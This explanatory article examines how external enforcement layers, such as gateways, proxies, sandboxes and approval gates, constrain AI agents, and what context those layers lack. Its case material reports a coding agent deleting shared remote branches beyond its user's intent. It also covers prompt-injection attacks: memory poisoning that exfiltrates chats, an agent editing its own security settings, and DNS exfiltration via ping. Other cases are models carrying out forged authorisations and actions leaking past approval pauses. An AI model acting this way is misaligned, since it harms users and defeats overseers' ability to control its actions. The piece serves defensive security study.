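# The context gap between external enforcement layers and the AI agents they constrain

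## What is an external enforcement layer, and what context does it lack?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. To carry out a task, the model requests operations, such as running a command or sending an email, and uses the results to choose what to do next. People who deploy agents can constrain them internally, through training, written instructions and checks in the agent's own program. They can also use an external enforcement layer, a component that the agent cannot modify and that allows, refuses or delays its actions. Network proxies and sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs) are examples. An external layer is harder for the agent to subvert, but it usually has less information about what the user asked for and why the agent is acting.

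Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal log of coding-agent incidents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In git, the program most developers use to track versions of code, a branch is a separate line of work. Developers keep some branches on their own machines and share others through a remote repository on a service such as GitHub. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's reasons for blocking this are that the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

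### How a request becomes a deletion

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop step by step. When a user's message arrives, the harness (the program around the model) gathers stored notes about the user, the session so far and descriptions of the available tools, and sends them to the model with the message. If the model's reply contains a tool call (a structured request to perform an operation with given arguments), the harness parses and runs it, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the updated list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a step limit.

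The agent in the branch example made at least two tool calls, one to list the branches and one to delete some of them. The model only produced text, which the harness turned into a command. The operating system ran the command, and a request went over the network to the server that held the branches. Somebody could put a check at any of these points.

The check has to stop the effect, a change or message that becomes visible outside the agent's own environment. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) counts file writes and network requests as effects but excludes temporary files an agent makes for its own use. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) separates a tool's effect from its output, the value it returns to the agent. For the listing, the output matters. For the deletion, the output is a line of text reporting success, and the effect is that colleagues lose their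 branches.

A policy specifies which effects are acceptable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines it as a set of constraints on actions and information flows, set by an authorised user, administrator or developer. Text that the agent reads cannot make the policy more permissive. In this case, a policy might require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it deletes a remote branch.

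The same delete command could also have resulted from prompt injection, in which text in material the agent reads makes it follow someone other than its user. For example, a file in the repository might tell any AI that reads it to remove the release branches. This works because the user's request and the file's contents reach the model in one stream. The agent would then be a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that serves the wrong party. The problem has been in the security literature since 1988, and *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) credits the name to Hardy. The agent's original mistake isn't quite a confused deputy problem, since no outsider gained from it. But an ordinary permission check fails in both cases because the user has the right to delete remote branches and the agent acts with the user's credential, which makes the request valid.

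### Six places to check it

The table follows the deletion outward from the model to the server.

| Place | What it observes | What it cannot know | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The user's words, the branch list, everything else in the conversation | What the user meant and did not write | Anyone whose text reaches the conversation |
| Harness | The same conversation, plus each tool call before it runs | The user's unwritten meaning; what a script does once it has started | Any code that runs with the harness's privileges, including code the agent wrote |
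| Tool gateway | Tool name, arguments and result of each call that passes through it | The conversation, unless someone forwards it; commands the agent runs in a shell | Whoever administers the gateway |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The task; the contents of encrypted traffic | Whoever controls the machine or breaks its kernel |
| Network proxy | The destination and, if it decrypts traffic, the git request itself | Why the request was sent | Whoever administers the proxy |
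| Repository host | The account, the branch and the operation | Whether a person or an agent sent the request, and on what instruction | The host's staff, and anyone with administrator rights on the repository |

The model has the most context, and a developer can tell it to ask before deleting anything remote. Pirch and colleagues note that such guidance works only if the model follows it, so later text can override it. Even a model that spots the problem may go ahead. In tests with forged authorisations, *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* recorded 509 executions by models, including 25 in which a single response both called the claim forged and carried out the action. Other models stopped once they noticed the forgery.

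A check in the harness is ordinary code, so a prompt cannot persuade it to ignore a rule, and it has access to the whole conversation. Errico's specification rates several placements on context and resistance to bypass, and gives code inside the agent's runtime "full" for context and "medium" for resistance. These ratings are one independent researcher's judgement, not measurements. A tool call can still reach the outside by a path the developer forgot to cover. Worse, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent able to write code can in principle write code that gets around its own guardrails. Pirch and colleagues found the conditions for this in many of the personal-assistant agents they surveyed, where the model, tools, memory and file access all operate in one trust domain.

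The tool gateway is a separate server between the agent and its tools. It would receive a call such as "delete branch", with the branch's name as an argument, but not the user's instruction to "clean up old branches". Errico notes that a gateway has no access to the user's original request or the agent's reasoning unless someone includes them in the call. This is partly deliberate. Model Context Protocol (2026), the documentation of a standard for connecting models to tools, says that tool servers should not read the whole conversation, as a design principle, because the full history belongs with the application the user is running. This protects the user's privacy, but it leaves any check at the tool's end with only the context that the application sends. The gateway might not even receive the call, because a coding agent would probably delete the branches by running a git command in a shell.

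An operating system check does cover the shell. On Linux, an administrator can use a facility called eBPF to load small monitoring programs into the kernel, the core of the system. Errico rates this placement highest of all on resistance to bypass but gives it "none" for context. The monitor would record that git started with certain arguments, opened a connection and wrote some encrypted bytes. If the agent had instead used a short script to call the hosting service's web interface, the arguments would reveal little, and the connection would look like any other connection to that service.

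How much a network proxy can detect depends on its design. Anthropic states in its sandboxing documentation that its network filter restricts which domains a program may reach and does not otherwise inspect the traffic, so it can only block or permit GitHub as a whole. The proxy in NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* distinguishes reading from writing. By default, it lets the agent fetch code but denies a push before it reaches the server. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy with finer control, where the agent holds only a limited credential. The proxy attaches the real token only after checking that credential and the contents of the git request, for example that the push goes to the one branch configured for the session. Since git sends a remote deletion as a kind of push, a rule like this should refuse to delete the colleagues' branches. But the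 proxy has no information about what the user wanted, so it would also refuse if the user had asked for exactly those deletions.

The last layer is the repository host, where every path to the shared branches ends, whatever tool or script the agent used. Errico recommends putting checks here when an organisation controls the service but not the agent. The host can apply any rule that depends on the account, the branch and the operation. But if a request carries the user's own credential, the host can't tell the agent from the user. If the user is an administrator, the agent may also be able to change the host's rules as well as test them.

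### Reference monitors and what they leave out

Security engineers already had a standard for judging such checks. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works. Anderson adds that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements. By this reasoning, if an operator exempts git from an agent's sandbox because git needs the network, git has to meet those requirements too.

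The requirement that an enforcement layer always be in the path is called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975 that the system must check every access to every object for authority (page reproduced in Levchenko's course slides, *Principles*, 2017). For the branches, a gateway that covers the tool call but misses the shell doesn't provide complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a reference monitor to span several proxies and gateways, as long as together they catch every relevant action before it happens and the agent cannot bypass them.

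The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the rules to hold. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it contains the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor, but not the model. However, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that the model often becomes a central part of the trusted computing base, even though its behaviour is probabilistic and hard to interpret. If only a line in the prompt protects the remote branches, the model is in the trusted computing base, even if nobody chose to put it there.

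A perfect reference monitor could still have allowed the deletion. Anderson's design assumes that the system has positively identified every user at all times, and Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that complete mediation needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. With an agent, the credential correctly identifies the user, but the user may not have wanted the action. Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement, which ensures that no effect gets out until the monitor releases it, from authorization, which is the choice of which effects to release. Isolation can guarantee confinement, and in their system it does so even if the agent is fully hostile. They offer no such guarantee for authorization, because it depends on what the user intended and where the agent got its instructions.

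### The context gap and the semantic gap

The context gap is the difference between the facts needed to make a correct decision about an action and the facts the enforcing component can observe. In the branch example, the needed facts include what the user wrote, what the user meant by "old", who else was working on the branches, and whether the user had approved anything similar. They also include provenance, a record of which source a value or instruction came from, which is needed to tell the user's request from a planted one. Getting these facts to a component outside the agent requires session binding, which means reliably tying an action to the user, task, delegation and approval behind it.

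The size of the context gap depends on the rule as well as on where it is enforced. A repository host has everything it needs to apply a rule that nobody may ever delete the branch called "main", so its context gap for that rule is zero. Errico calls such actions forbidden and has the system block them without consulting any context. Other rules need the history. In Errico's example of a violation, an agent that may query a customer database and send email queries the database and then immediately emails an outside recipient, when the user only asked for a sales summary for the company's leadership. Context can also excuse an action. Deleting database records looks alarming until one learns that the user said "clean up my test data". A component without that history will either block something the user authorised (a false refusal) or let through something the user did not (a missed violation).

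Rules that depend on context seem to be common. *ActPlane* (2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. It classed 64% of the statements as policies and reports that 74% depended on context that nobody could define statically beforehand. The sample covers only coding projects, and developers may put context-dependent rules in these files because access settings already cover the simpler ones. Still, the result suggests that fixed rules such as "never delete main" would cover only a minority of what developers want.

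Moving the check inside the agent does not eliminate the context gap. Anthropic worried that the user "may have only meant to delete local branches", and no message, file or tool result showed whether this was true. The model had the user's instruction, but it was ambiguous. Only the user could have clarified it, so a policy might require the agent to ask.

The semantic gap is the part of the context gap that arises when a rule is written in terms the enforcing component doesn't use. People write rules about tasks and recipients, while a kernel handles files and a proxy handles packets. *AgentSight* (2025) gives the example of the instruction to "find and fix the bug in the authentication module", which reaches the operating system as a series of calls that open files, start a compiler and launch tests, with no mention of a bug. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why this gap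 is a bigger problem for agents than for older software. A browser can make fine-grained decisions about cookies while the operating system beneath it makes coarse ones about files, so each layer enforces the rules that can be expressed in its own terms. An agent has no such intermediate layers between a sentence and a low-level action.

*AgentSight* uses "semantic gap" more broadly, for the whole distance between intent and action. The narrower sense is worth keeping because better translation can close a semantic gap, while the rest of the context gap needs a different remedy. For example, Anthropic's git proxy reads the git request, so it can apply a rule about branches to a push that would otherwise appear as a stream of encrypted bytes. The proxy can also identify that an agent is deleting a particular branch, but it has no way to determine whether the user asked for that.

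### Inside and outside as a scale

Enforcement can be more or less external to an agent. A rule can be in the model's weights through training, in the prompt, in code that shares a process with the agent, in a separate process on the same machine, or on a separate machine. Each step outward removes some ways of interfering with the rule. Hostile text can cause a model to ignore a rule in its prompt, but it cannot edit code. Code the agent runs might alter a check in its own process, but would need further privileges to alter one in another process. If the check is on a separate machine, the agent can interact with it only in ways that machine's network interface permits. Anthropic's deployment guidance applies the same idea by recommending that credentials stay outside the boundary around the agent, so that a proxy adds the key to each request and the agent never holds it.

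One product can occupy several of these positions. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that writes constraints into the agent's prompt, intercepts tool calls with a hook in the agent's host platform, and runs a standalone server that scans traffic between the agent and the model. By its own estimate, the written constraints work in about 95% of cases, and the other checks exist for the remaining 5%. The written constraints also give the model the reason for a restriction, so the model can plan around the restriction.

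Isolation depends on who can alter a component, and context depends on what information reaches it, so a component can gain one without losing the other. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes existing sandboxes as hard to bypass but unaware of intent, and guardrails as aware of intent but easy to bypass. This seems about right for current products, but a check can also be poor on both counts. Errico discusses hosted agents, where the customer controls only a policy service that the vendor consults before each action. A vendor could send that service only a tool name and its arguments, and could also leave some paths uncovered.

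Doing well on both is harder, because the most convenient source of context is the agent itself. *AgentKernel* proposes that one component judge the agent's intent before a tool starts and produce a list of permitted operations, to which the kernel then restricts the tool. The kernel's part is robust, but if the judging component had concluded that old branches included remote ones, the kernel would have enforced that mistake. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) puts its reviewer (a model or person that decides whether to permit a proposed action) in a separate process beside the agent. This isolates the reviewer's code, but the reviewer still relies on context the agent supplies, and the paper concedes that an attacker may manipulate that context to get approval for something unauthorised.

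An enforcement layer can get some context without relying on the agent. Errico recommends that a gateway receive the user's original request when the session starts, and Anthropic's auto mode gives its reviewing model the user's messages but none of the agent's own commentary. If the application sends the user's words directly to the enforcing component, the agent can't reword them, and the component gains context while staying isolated. In the branch case, the component would have the request "clean up old branches". That is enough to detect that the user didn't mention the remote repository, but not to determine whether they had it in mind.

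## How did computer security meet this trade-off before AI agents?

Security engineers faced the choice between context and isolation long before AI agents existed. The clearest example is intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers for signs of a break-in. An operator could install the detector on the monitored computer (the host) or outside it, on the network. A detector on the host can inspect running programs, files and logs, but an attacker who takes over the host can switch it off or make it send false reports. A network detector keeps working after the host is taken over, but it has to infer what is happening there from the traffic going in and out.

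Garfinkel and Rosenblum's 2003 paper, *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, distinguished two ways to defeat a detector: attack, which is tampering with the detector or something it relies on, and evasion, which is disguising malicious activity so that the detector fails to recognise it. Moving a detector off the host makes attack harder and evasion easier. For example, an attacker can craft packets whose effect on the host is hard or impossible to work out from the network.

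Placement also affects what happens when the detector crashes. If a detector on the host crashes, the host usually keeps running unprotected, which engineers call failing open. Network detectors usually fail open too, because many hosts share the connection and cutting it would take them all offline.

### Watching a machine from beneath

Garfinkel and Rosenblum addressed the trade-off by running the whole host inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, and putting the detector outside it. They called this approach virtual machine introspection. A program called a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, sits between the real hardware and the guest, which is the operating system and programs inside the virtual machine. The hypervisor can read all of the guest's memory and pause the guest at any time, but the guest cannot access the hypervisor's memory. If the detector crashes,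 the hypervisor can keep the guest paused while the detector restarts, so the system can fail closed.

All of this depends on the hypervisor being hard to break into. Garfinkel and Rosenblum pointed to research hypervisors of about 30,000 lines of code, small enough that engineers could reasonably hope to get them right. Widely used hypervisors are much bigger, but still far smaller than the systems they contain. In their 2014 survey *SoK*, Jain, Baig and colleagues counted half a million lines in the Xen hypervisor and 12 million in the Linux kernel. They also found 24 reported vulnerabilities for Xen and 903 for Linux over about eight years.

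Garfinkel and Rosenblum built a prototype, Livewire, and ran six small policies against publicly available attack tools, including several rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. One policy, the "lie detector", compared the guest's own list of running programs with a list that Livewire reconstructed from the guest's memory. Since the rootkits hid their programs from the guest's list, the mismatch exposed them. Another policy had the hypervisor make sensitive parts of the guest's kernel read-only, which stopped every kernel backdoor in the test set from installing itself. The test was small and ran on one laptop, and nobody had designed the attacks with Livewire in mind.

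Even with full access to memory, Livewire lacked some context that older tools had. One of its policies searched all of memory for strings typical of known attack tools. The string "adore", the name of a rootkit, works well as a sign of infection for tools that scan files on disk, because its location is part of the evidence. When Livewire searched all of memory, overly general strings like this one caused false alarms.

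### From raw memory to a list of programs

A hypervisor has access to registers, pages of memory and disk blocks, while people write security rules about programs, files and users. The term "semantic gap" for this mismatch comes from a 2001 proposal to move ordinary operating systems into virtual machines and add security services underneath them. Some of those services, such as logging enough to replay the machine's entire execution, are unaffected by the gap. But anyone who wants to know which network connection caused the password file to change has to reconstruct files and connections from the raw record. According to the proposal, this might be impossible if an intruder had modified the operating system.

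Jain and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of listing the programs running in a Linux guest. Linux keeps a record with more than 50 fields, called a `task_struct`, for each running program and links the records in a chain. The kernel's source code defines the layout, so a tool can work out the byte positions of the program's name and number within a record. The tool starts at the first record, reads the bytes at those positions, follows the link to the next record and repeats. Each record, a few thousand bytes of memory, yields an entry such as "process 231, sshd".

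The list is correct only if the guest still keeps its records in the expected way. Linux tracks programs in two structures, a chain for listing them and a tree for deciding which one runs next. A rootkit can remove its own program from the chain and leave it in the tree. The program keeps running, but a tool that follows the chain misses it, even though the tool works correctly and the attacker can't reach it. An attacker who also controls the kernel's code can swap two fields in the record, so that the tool mistakes one value for the other.

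After reviewing about twelve years of this research, Jain and colleagues concluded that the semantic gap had become two problems. The "weak" semantic gap is the engineering work of building tools that translate memory into programs and files, which they considered largely solved. The "strong" semantic gap is getting reliable information out of a guest that may be hostile. They considered it unsolved because every existing solution assumed a benign guest. The tools learned the layout of the kernel's records from source code or a clean copy, then relied on the monitored guest to keep using that layout. This often contradicted the reason for using introspection, which was that nobody could trust the guest.

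Garfinkel and Rosenblum had already described such an attack. Some security tools checked whether anyone had altered the kernel's table of system calls (the requests programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file). Attackers responded by making the kernel use a different table while the tools kept inspecting the old one. Livewire blocked the most obvious versions of this attack but left many other structures unprotected, and Garfinkel and Rosenblum called the problem of keeping a consistent view fundamental to their approach.

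Reading the guest's data can also endanger the detector. If an attacker links a chain of records into a loop, a tool that follows the chain may never finish. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's detector was most exposed where it read the guest's data for context, so they treated everything from the guest as tainted and ran the code that interpreted it in a separate process, which the rest of the detector could kill and restart.

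In other cases the guest never records the information the monitor needs. Jain and colleagues describe a malicious kernel module that copies data from an application's memory straight into the queue of outgoing packets. At that point in the networking code, nothing indicates which program or connection a packet came from, so a snapshot of memory would show an ordinary packet waiting to be sent.

### Putting the monitor inside the program

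Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, took the opposite approach and merged the monitor into the program it constrains. They argued that separating the two slows the program, because the processor has to switch back and forth between them, and limits which policies the monitor can enforce. For example, a monitor that runs only at system calls can't restrict how a helper application uses a browser's own resources when that use involves no system call.

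The email viruses Melissa and Love Bug spread through scripts hidden in messages. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper explain in *A Language-Based Approach to Security* that the mail program ran the script and the kernel had no opportunity to intervene. The script had all the privileges of the user who opened the message, so it could read the address book and send copies of itself to the user's contacts. The operating system treated all of this as done on the user's behalf. A better rule would have had to distinguish the user from the script's author. An enforcement layer needs roughly the same distinction when an agent reads a planted instruction.

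Erlingsson and Schneider's design became known as the inlined reference monitor. A tool called a rewriter inserts checks into a finished program before it runs. For example, to enforce the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, the rewriter adds a variable that records whether the program has read a file. It inserts code to set the variable before each instruction that reads a file, and a test before each instruction that sends a message. The test halts the program if the variable is set. The rewriter can leave most other instructions unchanged because they are irrelevant to the rule.

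An uncooperative program might try to reset the variable or jump past the test. In the Java version, the language's type rules prevent both. The original program has no valid way to refer to the added variable, and it cannot jump into the middle of the inserted code because that code contains no labels to jump to. The designers also had to forbid some Java features that would have let programs bypass the checks, such as loading new classes while the program runs.

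The version for Intel processors had no type rules to rely on, so its rewriter added more checks to confine the program's writes to its own data and its jumps to legitimate destinations. Every instruction that could tamper with the monitor then had a check directly before it. This argument holds only for the output of one compiler, whose code never modifies itself. In both versions, the protection comes from restrictions on what the program can do, and people have to trust the rewriter that imposes them. Vanoverberghe and Piessens note in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language* that it is hard to guarantee that an inlined monitor intercepts every relevant event in a modern object-oriented language.

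The Java version gained much more context than the Intel version. Compiled Java code keeps the names of classes, methods and types, so a rule can refer directly to the method that reads a file. Intel machine code loses nearly all of this and doesn't even represent functions explicitly, so anyone writing a rule had to search for sequences of instructions that looked like function calls. There can therefore be a semantic gap even when the monitor is inside the program. Erlingsson and Schneider judged that neither prototype could become a practical tool and based the next generation on Java.

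One rule studied in that work, Java's "stack inspection" policy, needs context from inside the program. It permits or denies an operation based on the chain of callers that led to it, so untrusted code can't get a privileged library to act for it. An observer of system calls alone would not see that chain. *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 2000) presents two implementations of the policy using inlined monitors, one of which performed competitively with Java's built-in mechanism.

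### Checking system calls from outside

Other researchers left the program unmodified and checked its system calls from a separate process. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) give the example of a web browser that opens a downloaded document in a viewer called Ghostscript. The document format allowed a file to contain commands that read and wrote other files or started programs, so a user who only wanted to look at a page could end up running a stranger's commands. With system-call checking, the kernel stops the viewer at each call and waits for the checker's decision.

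In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) drew on several rounds of designing and building such a tool, and warned that an implementer who overlooks the pitfalls can build one that is easy to circumvent. A basic difficulty is that the checker has to keep its own copy of information held by the kernel. On Unix systems, for example, a program refers to an open file by a number. When the program asks to write to file 5, the checker has to work out which file that is, so it might keep a table and update it whenever the program opens something. But a program can also make one number refer to the same file as another, or receive an open file from a different program. If the checker's author forgot one of these routes, the table may list file 5 as a harmless temporary file after the program has pointed it at something else, and the checker would then apply its rule correctly but to the wrong file.

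A copy can also go out of date between the check and the action. Suppose the checker approves a request to open a file by name, but before the kernel acts on it, another process replaces the file with a symbolic link, which redirects to a different file. One remedy is to open files only through a sequence of calls that never follows such links, but this breaks any program that uses them legitimately. Another is for the checker to work out the final name and substitute it for the one the program supplied, so that the kernel acts on the name the checker examined. Researchers are still working on the general technique. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) revisits its pitfalls and proposes a new system, K23.

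### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, who had set out the principle of complete mediation with Schroeder in 1975, later worked on the more general question of where to place a function in a layered system. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1981), which is mainly about communication between computers, argues that functions placed at low levels may be redundant, or of little value compared with the resources they require.

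Copying a file between two computers shows why. One computer reads the file from its disk and divides it into packets, the network carries them, and the other computer reassembles the file and writes it to disk. A perfectly reliable network protects only the middle step, so a disk error or a bug in the copying program can still corrupt the file. To make sure the copy is correct, the receiving computer has to compare the file it wrote to disk with the original. Once it does that, the network's error correction can save time but isn't needed for correctness.

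By the same reasoning, a check in a kernel or network proxy cannot be enough on its own. This seems to favour checking inside the agent, where most of the context is, but both computers in the example are working to deliver the file, whereas an enforcement layer exists because the agent might be wrong or under someone else's influence. Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* accordingly stresses trust as a criterion for choosing between local and end-to-end implementation.

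The original argument allows for this. Saltzer and his co-authors call it a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and advise care in identifying the end points, in a passage that Witchel (2025) reproduces for students in *End-to-end Arguments in System Design*. For the agent that deleted remote branches, the best candidates for end points are the user who made the request and the repository that held the branches. The agent is between them, in the position of the network. On this reading, the end-to-end check would be for the user to confirm the list of branches before the repository deletes them. A computer can resend a corrupted file but may not be able to restore a deleted branch, so a crude barrier at a lower level is worth more here than in file transfer.

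### What carries over to agents

Drifting state causes almost the same problem for gateways that constrain AI agents. Suppose a gateway receives the user's request, "clean up old branches", at the start of a session. Ten minutes later the user adds, "but leave the release branches alone". Unless someone forwards the second message, the gateway holds an outdated copy of the task, much as the system-call checker held an outdated table of files. As with the kernel's files, the safest remedy is to consult whatever holds the current version. For an agent, that is the application that receives the user's messages.

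The strong semantic gap also applies to AI agents. An external layer that relies on the agent's own account of its purpose is like a hypervisor that relies on a hostile guest's records. Jain and colleagues suggest an approach based on InkTag, a system that treats the operating system beneath an application as untrusted. The application sends each request to the operating system and reports it directly to the hypervisor. When the operating system acts, it must identify the request it is acting on, and the hypervisor checks the action against the application's report. An agent could similarly have to link each tool call to a request that the enforcement layer received directly from the user. InkTag's check is exact because a request to map a file into memory has a precise meaning, which a user request like "clean up old branches" lacks.

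The older solutions don't fully transfer to AI agents, mainly because the meaning of a user's request isn't fixed or written down in code. The weak semantic gap was solvable because the Linux source code defines what a process record contains. New versions come out every two or three months and can break the tools, but the layout is fixed within each version. No source code defines which of the user's branches are "old", and the user can change the task with the next message.

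Inlined monitors also need a finished program to rewrite. The rewriter can find every instruction that sends a message because all of them exist before the program starts. An agent chooses its next command as it runs, and may write a new script to carry it out. Developers could use the technique on the harness, which is an ordinary program, to protect its checks from other code in the same process. They have no equivalent technique for protecting a rule written in the model's prompt.

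Even a perfectly enforced rule may be wrong for the next task. A rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file makes sense for a small program from an unknown source that has no reason to do both. But an agent needs to do both when a user asks it to read a report and email a summary to a colleague.

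## What goes wrong when enforcement sits inside the agent?

Enforcement inside an agent tends to fail in one of two ways. If the model itself enforces a rule, text that misleads the model about its task can also mislead it about the rule. If ordinary code enforces the rule, the code may depend on a settings file, a process or a schedule that it shares with the agent.

### When the model is the enforcer

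*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A kernel has to handle any system call a hostile program might make. An agent's enforcement layer likewise has to handle any action the model might request, and its guarantees should still hold if the model is replaced or turns out to have a backdoor. A well-behaved model makes the other defences more effective, but they shouldn't depend on it.

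Researchers tried for years to make image classifiers robust to manipulated inputs, but attackers repeatedly got past the defences, and the same has happened with language models. Processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which makes it harder for an attacker's data to run as code. Language models have no equivalent way to keep instructions apart from data. Developers can train a model to respect markers around untrusted text, but persistent attackers have got past those too, and the paper conjectures that they always will.

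Even a model that ignored every instruction in the material it read would not solve the problem. False data could still end up in the arguments of a tool call. The model would also be less useful, since people want agents to follow the instructions in some material, such as the documentation for an unfamiliar service.

An attack on ChatGPT's Mac app shows how a misled model can undermine its own later behaviour. The app's memory feature kept information about the user for future conversations. Instructions in a web page or document could get the model to save the attacker's text as a memory. In later conversations the model followed that text and sent what the user wrote to the attacker's server, by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's words. No rule outside the model kept untrusted text out of the memory or stopped the app from contacting arbitrary servers. Either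 restriction should have broken the attack, even if nobody recognised the malicious text.

The paper classifies eleven real attacks, including this one, by the security principles they broke. Many broke more than one.

| Principle | Attacks that broke it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: sensitive data must not reach untrusted places | 11 | Microsoft 365 Copilot hid private data in a harmless-looking link, which sent it to the attacker when the user clicked |
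| Least privilege: a component gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 | The coding agent Devin had a tool that could open any port, and used it to put its whole file system online |
| Complete mediation: every request passes the check | 3 | Command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal unfiltered, and the terminal obeyed control codes hidden in it |
| Tamper resistance: nobody can alter the trusted components | 2 | The coding agent Amp could edit its own security settings |
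| Allowance for human weakness | 2 | A web page led an agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal, a trick that usually targets people |

All eleven attacks began with planted text that the model acted on. The counts don't measure how often each principle fails in practice. Ten of the attacks come from one researcher's blog, and most were meant to steal data, so they were bound to break the rule about information flow. The classification also involves some judgement. For example, the paper's discussion of the memory attack includes a breach of least privilege that its table leaves out.

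### When the check is code that the agent can affect

Amp had a check in ordinary code, a list of commands that the agent could run without asking. But the list was in a settings file that the agent could edit, so a planted instruction could get the agent to add the attacker's commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the computer's domain name, so an attacker could get the agent to leak a secret key by putting it in the name. Amp's check failed because of where its settings were stored, but the gap in Claude Code's rule would have been a problem wherever the rule was enforced.

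A check can also fail because of when it runs. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) examined six open-source frameworks, which are libraries for building an agent's harness: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. All six have some way to stop an agent, and five can pause for a person's approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run.

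Khan tested four guarantees that an operator would expect from these controls. The tests used small programs without any model, so the results apply only to the frameworks.

| Guarantee | How it failed | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: nothing the pause should hold back takes effect before the person decides | A parallel action ran during the pause | All five frameworks with an approval gate |
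| Rejection: a rejected action never takes effect | The action had already happened | The same five |
| Resumption: each action takes effect at most once | The framework reran the step from the start and repeated the action | Both versions of LangGraph |
| Cancellation and timeout: nothing takes effect after the caller sees the run stop | Unfinished work carried on and completed | Cancellation in all six, at least for some kinds of tool; timeouts in both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft Agent Framework |

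Khan calls the approval failure a "sibling leak". Suppose that in one step, a customer-service agent plans to issue a refund, which needs approval, and to email the customer that the money is on its way. The framework runs both actions in parallel. It pauses the refund, but the email goes out before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject the plan, so even an immediate rejection would be too late to stop it.

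To find out when this happens, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the gate on its own path.

Khan doesn't call these failures bugs. The frameworks' developers never formally promised the four guarantees, but the documentation and control names suggest them. An operator who requires approval for a refund presumably isn't thinking about how the framework schedules parallel work.

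### How often real models trigger the leak

The leak matters only if a model requests actions in a combination that causes it. Khan gave four models three tasks that tend to produce such combinations, and ran each task 100 times per model in LangGraph. A run counted as a trigger if the model requested a consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. The test workflow then put the approval pause on one path and the consequential action on a parallel one. The action went ahead during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model.

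Every run that triggered the combination leaked. Khan points out that this is close to what the scheduling results predict, so how often models produce the combination is more informative. They did so in 18% of runs on three tasks picked for the purpose, and GPT-4o, which did it most often, was already old by July 2026.

Ordinary benchmark episodes didn't trigger it. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations that other researchers wrote. The model requested a consequential action in 71 of those turns and never paired one with a harmless lookup. Both models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. But in nine of its 52 turns with consequential actions, GPT-4o requested two or more of them together, which Khan considers a more serious variant.

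This caution seems to depend on the task. When Khan wrote tasks with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause a model to combine requests. When Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 19 for Llama, seven for Claude and none for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In all 121 of those runs, the refund went through during the pause that was supposed to hold it. The everyday risk from this flaw looks small, but the approval button gives operators less protection against planted instructions than it appears to.

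### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that must release every consequential action before a tool carries it out. Before a tool sends an email, for instance, it submits the action to SoundGate with an identifier for the run, a key that names the action (such as "refund" and an order number) and a flag for whether it needs approval. SoundGate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if it has already released the same action. Otherwise it holds an action that needs approval until a person decides, and releases any other action at once.

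The framework may still run things in parallel, repeat a step or leave work running after a cancellation. This no longer matters for actions that go through the gate, because the gate refuses repeated or late submissions. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate in place, no action leaked.

SoundGate has almost no context of its own. In the refund example, it would hold the email only if the developer had marked emails as needing approval. It can't distinguish a refund the customer is owed from one that an attacker planted, so the approver has to decide, and SoundGate enforces that decision.

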